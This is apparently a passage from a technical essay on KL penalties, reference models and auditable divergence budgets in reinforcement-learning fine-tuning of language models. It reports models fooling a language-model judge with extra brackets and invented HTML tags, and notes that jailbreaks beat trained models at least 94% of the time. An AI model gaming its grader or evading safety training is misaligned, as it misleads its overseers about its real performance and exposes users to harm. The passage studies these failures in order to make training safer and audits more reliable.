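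*UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in this respect. Hugging Face's configurations for reproducing published methods set the KL coefficient to zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO, GMPO and Lite PPO, and to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2.

Whether the penalty is needed seems to depend on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. When a fixed rule checked the answers, accuracy was 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers, accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it, compared with 37.5% before training. They observed models fooling the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. These are single runs, but the difference under the language-model judge is too large to dismiss as noise.

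Recipes without a KL term usually still clip their updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. Even if clipping strictly enforced DAPO's upper factor of 1.28, a token could become a thousand times more probable in 28 rounds. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that clipping doesn't limit how far the policy moves overall.

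*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes KL from the copy of the policy that generated the current batch, because its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no original model to use as a reference. Without the penalty, its GRPO baseline got worse during training when rewards came only at the end of a task. Such a penalty helps stability, but it limits how far the policy moves on each batch, not how far it moves over the whole of training.

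### Should the reference move?

The argument for moving the reference is that it influences the best policy under a KL penalty however long training lasts, as *Reward Budgeting* notes. If the first model almost never produces a good method for solving a problem, the penalty keeps discouraging that method long after the evidence for it is overwhelming. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically refreshes its reference to follow progress "without allowing a single large drift", although many small drifts in the same direction remain possible.

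A newer checkpoint can also be the better reference for safety if the company has evaluated it and watched it in use, since the original model may never have had any users. This argument applies only to checkpoints with such a record. Gorbatovski and colleagues reset the reference at fixed intervals, and Liu and colleagues reset it when training stalled. Neither rule requires a safety evaluation of the new reference.

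The case for a fixed reference is that other parts of the system still depend on the first model. Developers usually train the reward model on that model's responses, and resetting the reference doesn't retrain the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues offer some evidence that this matters less than one might expect. In their summarization runs, the reward model's errors on the policy's current responses fell late in each stage, after the reward had stopped rising. But better scores on the trained task don't establish safety. When Gorbatovski and colleagues attacked their models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, the attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time with either kind of reference.

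A fixed reference also prevents small permitted changes from accumulating unnoticed. If each new checkpoint may at most double the probability of any response relative to the previous one, a harmful response can become 1,024 times more probable after ten checkpoints.

The training penalty and the budget can use different reference distributions. The penalty can use a recent checkpoint to keep updates stable, while the budget limits divergence from the original reference. When a useful policy would exceed that budget, the developer can run a new evaluation of it and openly adopt it as the new reference. This takes more work than an automatic reset, but resets that renew a safety budget ought to be rare enough for the developer to do that work each time.

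### What an auditable record contains

An outside auditor needs enough information to reconstruct both distributions and repeat the measurement. The table shows a record for the policy that always answers D, after the single reset described at the start.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| First reference | Hash of the base model's weights |
| Current reference | Hash of the checkpoint that produces D half the time, with the date, the reason for the reset and the evaluations it passed |
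| Policy | Hash of the final weights |
| Prompts | Exact system prompt, and the set of prompts used for the average |
| Sampler | Temperature 1, no truncation or penalties, for the policy and both references |
| Constraint | None (otherwise its full text and the program that checks it) |
| Divergence from the current reference | KL(policy‖reference) = 1.00 bit |
| Unit | Bits per whole response, averaged over prompts |
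| Cumulative divergence | KL(policy‖first reference) = 4.32 bits |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the weights changes it. A model's name is not enough, since a provider can update the weights without changing the name. If the sampler uses temperature or truncation, the record should give the order of the steps and the software version. It should also list the sampler for each purpose. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained at temperature 1.2 but evaluated at 0.6 with top-p 0.95. The developer should file the sampler settings and the constraint before training, so that it can't later choose a temperature or constraint that makes the results look better.

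The direction of the KL matters because the two directions can give very different numbers. The trained policy from the earlier sections diverges from the raw distribution by 1.34 bits, but the raw distribution's divergence from that policy is infinite, because the policy never produces A. Gorbatovski and colleagues use both directions, putting the policy first in their training objective and the reference first when they explain overoptimization. Zhang and Ba point out that K3, the estimator common in GRPO, estimates the divergence with the policy first, but differentiating it directly gives the gradient for the opposite direction. A program can therefore log one divergence while its updates reduce the other.

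The unit affects training as well as reporting. Per-token divergences add up to the whole-response figure, but Zhang and Ba show that penalizing them separately produces different updates. A whole-response penalty makes each token's update depend on the divergence of everything that follows that token, while their token-level penalty counts only the divergence at the token's own position. They recommend the token-level version for long reasoning. If a developer trains with one unit and sets the budget in the other, the record should state both.

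The developer has to measure the cumulative divergence directly, by sampling responses from the current policy and scoring them under both the policy and the first reference. This takes fairly few samples. In the example with normal distributions, individual log-ratios at a divergence of 100 nats have a standard deviation of about 14 nats, so 100 responses give the average with a standard error of about 1.4 nats. The measurement requires the first reference's weights, so the developer should keep them for as long as the budget applies. Without them, an auditor can't recover the total, even from careful records of the KL of each stage.
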